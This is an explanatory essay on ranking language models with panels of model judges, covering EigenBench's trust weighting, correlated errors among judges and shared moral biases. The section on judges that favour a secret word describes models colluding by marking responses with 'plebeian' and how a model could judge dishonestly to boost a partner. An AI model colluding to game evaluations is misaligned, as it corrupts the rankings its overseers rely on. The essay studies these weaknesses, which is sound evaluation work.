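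Two models first respond to the same scenario, usually a question from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They aren't shown the constitution or told that their responses will be judged. A third model then reads the constitution and both responses, without the names of the models that wrote them. It comments on each response separately and, for each criterion, either picks the better one or declares a tie. In an example from the conference slides of Chang and colleagues, which asks how humans will become extinct, Claude 4 Sonnet prefers Grok 4's answer to DeepSeek v3's, which it judges cynical. The judge sees every pair in both orders, and a reversed preference counts as a tie.

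The next step is to fit a statistical model to these choices. Each judge i has a list of numbers uᵢ, called its judge lens, which describes what it pays attention to. Each model j has a list vⱼ, its disposition, which describes how it behaves in the same respects. The product uᵢ·vⱼ, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, measures how much judge i likes model j's responses. Leaving ties aside, the probability that judge i prefers model j to model k is

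exp(uᵢ·vⱼ) / (exp(uᵢ·vⱼ) + exp(uᵢ·vₖ)).

The lenses allow judges to interpret the same constitution differently. When Claude 3.5 Haiku played twenty historical figures, the lenses for kindness ran from secular to religious, with Richard Feynman and Lenin towards one end and Pope Francis at the other. The panel judged Martin Luther King the kindest and Lenin and Nietzsche the least kind.

The fitted numbers then give the trust matrix T. Its entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that judge i would choose model j's response as the best of all the models' responses, which without ties is

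Tᵢⱼ = exp(uᵢ·vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ·vₖ).

If a judge's products for three models are 1, 0 and −1, it gives them 67%, 24% and 9% of its trust. The final scores t satisfy

t = tT, or tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢTᵢⱼ,

which is the calculation from the example with three judges. Chang and colleagues describe it as a rotating judgeship. Each judge chooses as its successor the model that it thinks answered best, and a model's score is the share of time it spends as judge.

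The main test for kindness used eight models and about 30,000 comparisons. The paper reports scores on the Elo scale from chess, which can be converted back into shares of influence. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest share, at 16.8%, and Llama 4 Maverick the smallest, at 8.6%. Equal weighting would give each model 12.5%. The rankings also depended on the constitution. Kimi K2 came first for deep ecology and last for conservatism, so the scores can't simply measure which model is the most capable.

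### Do kinder models judge kindness better?

EigenBench gives a model more influence as a judge if the panel likes its responses. Chang and colleagues explicitly assume that a model whose behaviour fits the constitution better is also a better judge of whether other models' behaviour does, though they doubt that this always holds. In a footnote, they say that kind models are probably better at judging kindness, but that plainspoken models may not be better at judging plainspokenness. Their slides leave out this doubt and call the premise a "key insight".

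There is some evidence that models that answer questions well also judge answers well, at least when the questions have correct answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found correlations between the two abilities of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for general knowledge and 0.90 for programming. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found a weaker link when models judged whether responses were safe. Models' knowledge correlated with their skill as judges at 0.62 and 0.68 on two sets of prompts, with many exceptions, and their ability to follow instructions did not correlate significantly with that skill.

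Nordfors (2026) disputes the premise in *The Metanym Game*, in which twelve models write analogies between different subjects and rate the accuracy of one another's texts. Claude Sonnet 4's texts scored 6.95 for accuracy, close to the best model's 7.00, but it scored only 2.07 at spotting errors, while the best judge scored 7.78. Nordfors concludes that the strongest writers were middling judges. However, the top writer, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the second-best judge, and writing and judging scores correlate at about 0.68 across the twelve models. The judging scores are also shaky, since they are based on agreement with the panel and one judge's score ranged from 4.68 to 0.01 over three runs.

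So the premise seems roughly right for facts, with large exceptions, but none of this evidence shows that it holds for values. On subjective criteria such as beauty, Nordfors declines to weight judges by agreement, because this "would launder conformity into competence". EigenBench partly avoids this problem. A judge's weight depends on how others rate its responses, not on whether its verdicts match theirs, so a judge with unusual verdicts keeps its influence if the others rate its responses highly. But if a model sometimes tells people hard truths as a form of kindness, and the rest of the panel favors comforting responses, the panel will rate that model's responses as unkind, and its verdicts on kindness will then count for less.

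One test in *EigenBench* shows how much influence models can have over their own scores. Chang and colleagues used a constitution about being loving to compare six small models, including three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The original version came last with 1426, while a version prompted with the constitution scored 1579 and one that other researchers had trained on it scored 1573. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that the training worked and that EigenBench can measure a subjective trait. But when the scores are converted into shares of influence, the prompted and trained versions together have 52%. Models shaped by the constitution therefore had most of the influence over which models were judged to fit it best, and their self-preference could have raised their scores. Chang and colleagues could easily have checked whether the other four judges also put them first.

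A model's judging ability can also be estimated separately from its performance. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates, much as AGORA does, how sharply each judge's choices follow the models' inferred quality, so a model that gives poor responses can still have a lot of influence as a judge. The framework did better than unweighted methods on real benchmarks but, like AGORA, assumes that judges err independently.

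### Ranking models on science questions without the answers

Kindness has no answer key, so Chang and colleagues also tested their method on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology with known answers. They used 15 models, whose accuracy ranged from 31% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 84% (Grok 3 Mini). For each question, a judge saw two models' answers and chose between them without knowing which was correct.

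The resulting ranking had a Kendall's τ of about 0.77 with the ranking by accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average for random orderings. EigenBench put 93 of the 105 possible pairs of the 15 models in the same order as the accuracy ranking. Chang and colleagues calculate that a random ordering would do this well about once in 200,000 tries.

This is a good result for a method that doesn't use the answers, but most of the success came from separating strong models from weak ones. Nine of the 12 mistakes were among the eight most accurate models, where EigenBench ordered only 19 of 28 pairs correctly. It ranked Kimi K2, the third most accurate, eighth. Ranking frontier models would be more like the harder task of ordering those top eight.

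The trust scores also differ very little from equal weights, ranging from 0.048 to 0.076 when equal weighting would give each of the 15 judges 0.067. They shift only 4.5% of the total influence from some judges to others. If no two judges' trust in a given model differed by more than 0.05, the weights could change that model's score by at most 0.0023, while the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 0.028. The weights may have reordered nearly tied models, but the broad ranking must have come from pooling the judgments of 15 models, which a plain average also does. Chang and colleagues compare their ranking with a random one but not with a plain average, so the test doesn't show that weighting helped.

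If we knew the judges' accuracies, the best weights would be much less equal than EigenBench's. For independent judges answering questions with four options, where the wrong options are equally tempting, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is log(3p/(1 − p)). This formula gives Grok 3 Mini more than nine times the weight of GPT-3.5, while EigenBench gives it only about one and a half times the weight of GPT-3.5.

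Pooling works on GPQA because models that know the answer all choose the same option, while the others are spread over three wrong ones. When models rate one another's kindness, their agreement could equally well come from a style they all learned in training.

### Seven human judges

To check the kindness scores, seven people, including some of the researchers, compared the eight models' responses on about 50 scenarios each. Chang and colleagues fitted a list of trust shares for each person and measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences between their shares. A distance of 0 means two judges give each model the same share, and the maximum is 2. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a language model. The researchers concluded that language models match human judgments about as closely as people match one another's.

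The first figure is too low because the printed formula averages over all 7 × 7 = 49 pairs, including seven that compare a person with themselves and so always have a distance of zero. Leaving these out gives 0.3133 × 49/42, or about 0.366. By this measure, people were closer to the language models than to each other.

This could also happen because a moderate judge can be close to everyone without understanding anyone. Suppose one person gives two models 60% and 40% of their trust and another gives them 40% and 60%. The distance between these people is 0.4, but a judge who gives each model 50% is only 0.2 from either person, despite having no preference. Chance errors also push the human figures apart, because each person supplied only about 400 comparisons, while the language models had several thousand each. It would help to know how far people were from a judge that trusted all eight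 models equally.

The comparison also uses each language model's own trust shares, before the eigenvector calculation combines them, so it can't show whether the panel's weights brought the final ranking closer to people's views.

### Changing the scenarios and the panel

Chang and colleagues repeated the kindness test for five models with two other sets of scenarios: prompts that volunteers had written for a chatbot, and moral dilemmas about AI systems. They describe the scores as relatively consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first every time, but GPT-4.1 fell from third place on the Reddit questions to last on both of the other sets. Because a model's score is also its weight as a judge, changing the scenarios also changes how much each model's judgments count. Grok 4's score rose from 1468 on the Reddit questions to 1559 on the chatbot prompts, which raised its share of influence from 17%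 to 28%.

The wording of the constitution mattered less. Five models each wrote a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles, and the standard deviation of a model's scores across the five versions was at most 16 points. No model seemed to benefit from having written the constitution.

EigenBench also reports how scores changed when judges were added to a panel of four. With the original four, Grok 4 scored 1501 and GPT-4.1 scored 1482. After Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku joined, Grok 4 fell to 1478 and GPT-4.1 rose to 1487, moving ahead of Grok 4. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13 points higher when Claude 3.5 Haiku was also on the panel. These changes are small, but they came from adding only one or two judges. Replacing most of a panel with models that share a different outlook would be a harder test.

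### Judges that favour a secret word

Models could collude if they could recognise each other's responses. In biology, the "greenbeard effect" occurs when a gene gives its carriers a visible sign and makes them favour others who have it. Chang and colleagues imitated this by telling copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to include the word "plebeian" in their responses and to prefer any response that contained it. They added between one and five of these copies to a panel of three ordinary personas.

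The greenbeards' scores rose quickly as their number grew. Chang and colleagues stress that the original three models' scores hardly changed, even when greenbeards were the majority. But they calculated these scores relative to the average of the original three, so the three couldn't all fall, and the result shows only that they kept roughly the same positions relative to one another. The greenbeards also didn't always follow the instruction to favour the secret word. The researchers expect that with a more forceful prompt, the greenbeards would dominate once they were a majority.

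In theory, colluders don't need a majority. Suppose there are two greenbeards and three honest judges, all with equally good responses. The honest judges notice nothing and give the greenbeards 40% of their trust, while the greenbeards keep 90% of theirs within their own pair. If g is the greenbeards' combined score, then

g = 0.4(1 − g) + 0.9g,

which gives g = 0.8. With a plain average of the five judges, the greenbeards would get only 60%. The eigenvector makes the collusion worse, because the trust that the greenbeards give each other also increases their weight as judges.

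Computer scientists met this problem in file-sharing networks, where some users answer requests with fake files. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, introduced the trust calculation that EigenBench uses. They relied on a similar premise, that users who provide honest files also tend to report honestly on others. To break up groups of colluders, they reserve a fixed share of the trust for a few users known to be honest. If we reserve 20% for the three honest judges in the example, the greenbeards' score becomes

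g = 0.8 × (0.4(1 − g) + 0.9g),

or about 0.53, down from 0.8.

In the EigenTrust simulations, with 40% of users colluding, about 87% of downloads were fake when users chose sources at random and about 10% when they used the trust scores. When no users were trusted in advance, collusion greatly increased the colluders' scores. A more effective attack used spies, who provided real files to earn a good reputation and then gave all their trust to partners who spread fakes. To spread 5,000 fake files, the spies had to provide only about 400 real ones, while colluders who mixed real and fake files themselves needed more than 1,000. The spies behave well but judge badly, which the premise rules out. A language model could do the same by giving kind responses but favouring a partner's unkind ones when it judges.

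### Adding fixed human judgments

Chang and colleagues use the same device to include people in EigenBench. Each person compares the models' responses, and the researchers turn these choices into a list h of trust shares. With one person, who has a fixed share p of the influence, the scores become

t = (1 − p)tT + ph.

The models can't reduce the person's share, however they rate one another. The person also has an indirect effect, because the models the person trusts gain influence as judges.

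Suppose a person who trusts only C joins the three judges introduced at the start. Without the person, C scores 0.21 and comes last. With p = 0.2, the scores are almost equal, at 0.33 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.33 for C. With p = 0.5, C leads with 0.55.

Giving weight to chosen people protects the ranking from the models' shared biases only as far as those people are free of them, and it adds any biases of their own. When Chang and colleagues tried it with six models and two people, the scores without human input mostly fell between the two people's, so a model's score would tend to rise or fall depending on which person was given weight. Kamvar and colleagues suggest trusting a very small number of users, such as the designers of the network, who have little reason to damage what they built. The designers of a moral panel may be just as sincere without being better judges of kindness. Chang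 and colleagues plot the scores for many combinations of weights on the two people, so readers can see how much the ranking depends on whom the developer trusts.

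## Nine language models that count as two votes

Most of the methods described so far assume that judges make their mistakes independently. Kohli tested this assumption on questions with an answer key. Nine language models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of short texts and decided whether the first text implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. Each model was right between 64% and 72% of the time. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

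### Counting effective votes

Each judge's errors can be recorded as a list, with 1 for every question it got wrong and 0 for every question it got right. The error correlation φ of two judges is the correlation between their lists. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes give no information about the other's, and 1 if both get exactly the same questions wrong. Across the 36 pairs of judges, the average φ̄ was 0.391. Two judges that are each wrong 32.5% of the time, the average for this panel, would both be wrong on 11% of questions if they erred independently. With a correlation of 0.391, they would both be wrong on 19%.

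A formula from survey statistics turns this correlation into an effective number of votes. If we average k numbers that each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation φ̄, the average has variance

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ̄) / k.

The average of n independent numbers has variance σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄).

For Kohli's panel, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/φ̄, or about 2.6. Five of the nine judges already provide 1.96 effective votes on average.

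This number measures independence and not accuracy. Nine people tossing coins would count as nine votes, although their majority would be worthless.

Averaging also reduces random noise much more than shared bias. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 but whose random errors are independent. Averaging their scores cuts the noise to 29% of one evaluator's, but reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, so the result is almost as biased as a single evaluator's score.

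### What the panel loses

Kohli simulated a panel whose judges had the same error rates as the real ones but made independent mistakes, and its majority was right about 94% of the time. The real majority was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%. The majority still scored 4.5 percentage points higher than the average judge, so voting is useful when you can't tell which judge is best.

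Hard questions could make judges err together even if they shared no biases. The simulation therefore used separate error rates for questions on which people mostly agreed, partly agreed or disagreed. The separate rates explained only 7% of the 22-point gap.

Unanimity was also much weaker evidence than it looked. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. The error rate would have been about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

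Some of these mistakes are debatable, because the answer key is a majority opinion. Of the 51 questions that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the question set where people disagreed most. But even on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes.

On the full set of questions, Kohli estimates that a panel of people would have 5.8 effective votes. On two other sets, the figures were 4.8 and 4.0 for people and about 2.4 and 2.5 for the models. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten answers at random from the hundred that people gave to each question. A real panel of colleagues with similar views might have fewer effective votes. People's careless slips also tend to be independent, which raises the human figure, so a higher number doesn't show that people are better judges.

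A panel with few effective votes can still be very accurate. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon had seven models, each with three prompts, check product descriptions. The 21 judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which reduced the panel to about 2.6 effective votes. Their majority still matched the final labels 95% of the time, and no single judge did better. An expert checked 100 of the unanimous verdicts and found no errors.

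This is a more favourable test than Kohli's. It is usually clear whether a product description mentions a silver finish, and the researchers had accepted most of the final labels because the panel agreed with them. The checked verdicts had also matched a label from the program that generated the data. Still, the result shows that we can't infer a panel's accuracy from its effective number of votes unless we also know how accurate its members are.

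### Different companies, similar mistakes

Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between judges' errors in Kohli's panel. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each company left seven judges with 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel of nine had.

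*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that mixing model families produced a larger drop in error correlation but almost no practical benefit. The study read true-or-false verdicts from the internal activity of 15 open models. With one method of extracting the verdicts, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another method, mixing families made the result slightly worse. How often two judges make the same mistake also depends on how often each is wrong, so adding a less accurate model from another family can cancel the benefit of diversity.

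Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore make a panel more accurate but less independent.

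The similarity can be stronger in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Asking one model several times adds even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that errors in repeated answers had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models on one benchmark, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five answers with a correlation of 0.94 count as about 1.05 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one answer and 48.2% with a majority vote over five.

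The average correlation between judges' errors doesn't determine how often all the judges are wrong together. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and every pair has an error correlation of zero. The formula gives three effective votes, but all three judges could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none, depending on how their mistakes overlap.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 language models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, more than twice the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. No choice of weights could have produced a correct answer to those 17 problems, because a weighted vote can only choose an answer that some model gave.

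### Why reliability weights did not help

Kohli also tried several ways of weighting the nine judges. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the main set of text pairs, on a second set of the same kind, on questions about which of two explanations fits a story, and on choices between two chatbot answers.

| Method | Text pairs | More text pairs | Explanations | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
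| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weights from true accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weights from true error correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Dawid–Skene, which doesn't use the answer key, did worse than majority voting on the main set and better only on the explanations. The next two methods used the answer key to set weights on some of the questions and were tested on the rest. Even so, weighting by accuracy gained at most 0.2 points, partly because the judges were similarly accurate on the main set. The standard formula for three options would give the best judge a weight only 27% higher than the worst judge's, so few verdicts could change.

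Weights based on error correlations improved results on three sets but lowered them by 2.5 points on the explanations. Correlations are hard to estimate precisely, and small errors in them can change the weights a lot.

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. Even if that is true, weighting could still have improved the verdicts. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap to independent voting on the second set and 41% on the chatbot answers. But that judge is hard to identify without an answer key, and shared errors make agreement between judges a misleading guide.

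The three-judge formula shows how. In the original example, the judges had accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and their average products were r₁₂ = 0.48, r₁₃ = 0.32 and r₂₃ = 0.24. Now suppose that the second and third judges share some of their mistakes, so that they agree on 80% of the questions instead of 62%. Then r₂₃ rises to 0.60, while everyone's true accuracy stays the same. The formula gives

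a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.60 = 0.256

a₂² = 0.48 × 0.60 / 0.32 = 0.900

a₃² = 0.32 × 0.60 / 0.48 = 0.400.

Taking square roots and converting to accuracies gives the following results.

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Weight from the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.97 | 3.64 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.49 |

The formula now gives the best judge the lowest weight and the two judges that share mistakes higher ones. The second judge's weight exceeds the other two combined, so it decides every verdict, and the panel is right 80% of the time. A simple majority would be right 83% of the time, and the first judge alone 90%. Given the shared mistakes, no rule does better than always following the first judge.

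In the example, the second and third judges' errors have a correlation of 0.49. Several pairs in Kohli's panel have higher correlations, so this amount of shared error isn't unusual.

Nothing in the three judges' votes would reveal the problem, because the wrong accuracies reproduce all three agreement rates exactly. A fourth judge would help. Suppose this judge has an accuracy of 0.75 and errs independently of the others, so that r₁₄ = 0.40, r₂₄ = 0.30 and r₃₄ = 0.20. If all four erred independently, the three ways of pairing them off would give the same product, a₁a₂a₃a₄. Instead we get

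r₁₂r₃₄ = 0.096

r₁₃r₂₄ = 0.096

r₁₄r₂₃ = 0.240.

The last product is too large, so some pair must share mistakes. The pair could be the second and third judges or the first and fourth, and we can't tell which from these numbers. A fifth judge, independent of the other four, would let us identify the pair, provided that only one pair shares mistakes.

### Modelling the shared causes of error

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of reasoning to larger panels. It assumes that scores depend on the hidden quality of each answer and on other hidden factors that sway several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. It first calculates how closely each pair of judges' scores is related after accounting for the other judges' scores. It then separates these relationships into a few direct links between particular judges and a small number of factors that affect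 many of them.

CARE has two versions. CARE-SVD treats the strongest common factor as quality and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow it. CARE-Tensor sorts the judges into three groups with few links between them, then infers the hidden factors from how the groups' scores vary together. This resembles the three-judge formula, with groups in place of single judges, but allows for a shared bias as well as quality.

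The researchers tested CARE with panels of 11 to 20 small models. On six sets of numerical ratings, CARE-SVD's scores were closer to the human ratings than any other method's, and its average error was 17% lower than that of a plain average. The paper's largest reported improvement, 26.8%, is over a majority vote on one set. The improvement over a plain average on that set was 9%.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six sets of yes-or-no questions and preferences.

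| Data | Plain average | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU, better answer | 72.6 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer answer | 71.7 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 63.4 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summaries | 68.3 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat both the plain average and Dawid–Skene on all six datasets, so modelling shared causes can help. CARE-SVD beat the plain average on only three, and on SHP, a dataset of preferences between online replies, it was 9 points worse. Someone without an answer key would have to choose between the two versions without knowing which suited the data.

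CARE also did better than the alternatives when the researchers tried to bias the judges by adding fake citations to answers, which should not have changed the scores. A plain average moved by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale and CARE-SVD's score by 0.23, so CARE-SVD removed less than a third of the effect.

The method has to tell quality apart from the other factors, and it usually does this by assuming that quality causes the strongest variation shared across the judges, while biases are weaker or affect only some of them. That is reasonable for summaries, where most judges can recognise a bad one. On moral dilemmas, the strongest shared factor could be a preference for doing nothing. CARE would then treat that preference as quality and could filter out a weaker factor that came closer to the right answer. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of human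 ratings when the assumption is in doubt, which brings back the need for an answer key.

### Moral biases that models share

There is good evidence that language models have had such a preference. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The first experiment tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 against 285 Americans, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The models favoured inaction more strongly than the participants did, even when acting could help more people.

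A preference for inaction isn't necessarily a mistake. Many philosophers think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it, and a model that knows little about someone's situation has some reason to advise caution. But the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so respect for moral rules can't fully explain it.

Unlike people, most models also tended to answer "no" in further experiments, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases appeared again with everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

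These models are now old, and newer ones may lean differently. In Huang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards "no", while GPT-5.6-Luna leaned the other way under neutral labels. Opposite biases can partly cancel in a panel, but a bias that all the judges share remains under any set of positive weights.

Some moral biases vary between models. Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models dilemmas involving people with different protected attributes, in 50,400 trials. Every model showed significant biases, but the preferences differed with the type of model and the dilemma. Open-source models, for instance, favoured marginalised groups more strongly. A panel of only open-source models would pass on that preference, while a mixed panel might dilute it.

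Some apparent moral agreement may also come from how researchers present the dilemmas. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" substantially changed models' responses. If several models favour whichever option comes first, they will agree on dilemmas for a reason unrelated to morality. Giving each judge the options in a different order would remove some of this agreement.

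How these biases affect weights depends on how many judges share them. Suppose four models on a panel of five usually advise against acting, and the fifth weighs each case on its merits. The four agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain, so an agreement-based method overrates them and underrates the fifth, as the three-judge formula did. In Madur's footbridge case, the majority that opposed pushing the stranger was also favoring inaction. The five models in Madur's study would count as about two votes at the average error correlation Kohli measured, but nobody has measured their error correlation on moral questions.

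### Shared insight or shared bias?

Nobody can calculate the correlation between two models' errors from their votes alone, because that requires knowing which verdicts are wrong. Suppose two models judge 100 dilemmas, agree on 80 and disagree on 20. If every agreed verdict is correct and each model is right on half of the rest, each is wrong on 10 dilemmas, they are never wrong together, and their error correlation is −0.11. If the votes are the same but half of the agreed verdicts are wrong, each model is wrong on 50 dilemmas, 40 of them in common, and the correlation is 0.60.

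Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this for panels that give scores. Write a judge's score as

score = quality + error.

Adding any amount h to the quality of an answer and subtracting h from every judge's error leaves all the scores the same. If a panel scores cautious advice two points higher than bold advice, the cautious advice may be two points better, or both may be equally good and every judge may overrate caution by two points. More judges or better statistics can't separate these possibilities without outside information or a further assumption.

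Contradictions can still expose some shared errors. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one of these statements is true, so we know that both models accepted the same false one without checking which one it is. After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models in a pair accepted, depending on the data.

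The same check could catch a shared tendency to say "no" on moral questions. If exactly one of two options is right, models that reject both share an error. If both options are acceptable, a model can deny that either is required without contradicting itself. But the check can't catch a shared preference for inaction, because a model that advises against acting however we word the question never contradicts itself. Gorbett and colleagues prove that we can't use unlabelled verdicts to distinguish a consistent error of this kind from agreement on the truth.

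We could calculate an error correlation by using people's verdicts as the answer key, but "error" would then mean disagreeing with people. This would count the models' extra preference for inaction as a shared error and miss any bias that people have too. For example, *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and language models both tend to blame driverless cars, a bias that would be scored as accuracy against human verdicts.

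One could instead assume that the correlation is similar on moral and factual questions, and treat a group of similar models as about two votes. Kohli's figure was fairly stable, between 1.9 and 2.5 across all tasks and prompts. But none of those tasks was moral, and companies train their models towards similar ideas of good behaviour, which could make the correlation higher. Reducing the combined weight of similar models also makes the panel less accurate when they are right, for example when four models agree because they have all noticed a serious objection.

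The origin of a shared view can be evidence of whether it is right. In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot strongly preferred inaction and tended to say "no", while the version without this training showed neither bias. The tendency to say "no" made the chatbot's advice depend on how the question was worded, so it is hard to defend as something the chatbot had learned about ethics. The preference for inaction is harder to judge, because the training could have taught the model either sensible caution or a habit of avoiding blame. Deciding between these explanations requires looking at the reasons for particular verdicts, because the number of models that share the preference doesn't distinguish them.

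## Choosing a moral adviser: consistency and reasons as evidence of reliability

Suppose a nurse must decide whether to report a colleague's mistake, and two friends give opposite advice. Asking more people won't help if they all share a bias, so the nurse needs a way to judge advisers individually. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *Sarah McGrath*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath explains why this is hard. We can tell which of two weather forecasters is better by looking outside, without knowing any meteorology. But when Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, disagree about what is right, we can only compare their answers with our own moral judgment.

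Michael Cholbi called this the credentials problem in 2007. He argued that moral experts could recognise one another but do not need advice, while people who need advice know too little to tell whether it is correct. So even if moral experts exist, the people who need them cannot identify them.

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, replies that most people are neither experts nor complete novices. Someone with generally sound judgment may know that they often miss what others find racially insensitive. They can reasonably trust a friend's judgment about racial insensitivity if the friend has proved sensible on matters they both understand. Another friend may reach the same conclusions faster, which helps when there is no time to think.

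This reply makes the choice of adviser depend on the chooser's own judgment. Suppose you test advisers on yes-or-no questions by comparing their answers with yours. If you are right with probability q, the adviser is right with probability p, and the two of you err independently, you will agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

| Your accuracy | Agreement with an adviser who is right 90% of the time | 60% of the time | 20% of the time |
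|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 58% | 26% |
| 60% | 58% | 52% | 44% |
| 30% | 34% | 46% | 62% |

Someone who is right 60% of the time would rank the three advisers correctly, but only after comparing many answers. Someone who is usually wrong would pick the worst adviser, who would confirm their mistakes, and those mistakes would then guide their choice of the next adviser. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor malicious.

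McGrath thinks some outside evidence exists, such as unrest in a society, which may be a sign of injustice. One could also check whether people's lives go better after they follow someone's advice. But what counts as a better life is partly a moral judgment, and a person who follows advice to cheat might have a life that goes very well.

### Signs of expertise

Other philosophers have looked for signs of expertise that we can recognise without knowing the right answers. Singer (2024) recalls arguing in his 1972 article "Moral Experts" that moral philosophers have an advantage because they are trained in argument, understand moral concepts and have time to think. In a later essay, he listed five qualifications: sound reasoning, an understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the main ethical theories, knowledge of the relevant facts, and time to reflect.

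McGrath objects that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would meet the criteria. Philosophy professors meet them far better and still disagree about all kinds of moral questions. If they split evenly on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, half of them are wrong despite meeting the criteria. Madur's five language models probably meet most of the criteria too, and they split on 21 of 100 scenarios.

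In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice in any subject could choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Nguyen reports that Goldman found track records the most promising, but on moral questions a track record requires an answer key. Other experts' agreement and appraisals help only if we can already identify those experts. A novice can hear the arguments, but a good debater can defend a bad position.

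Evidence of interests and biases is more useful. We can see that an adviser with shares in a meat company has a reason to say factory farming isn't wrong, even if we don't know whether it is. McGrath cites Montaigne's advice to ask a passing stranger when you are in a quarrel, because the stranger has nothing at stake. Having a stake is a reason to trust someone less, but a person without one may still have poor moral judgment.

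McGrath also proposes a kind of track record based on changes of mind. If you and I have often disagreed, and on reflection I have usually come to accept your view, I have some reason to think you are right about our current disagreements. Nguyen gives a similar case, in which a student thinks over an adviser's arguments and keeps finding them better than their own. The student can then rate the adviser as more reliable than themselves, which agreement alone could never justify.

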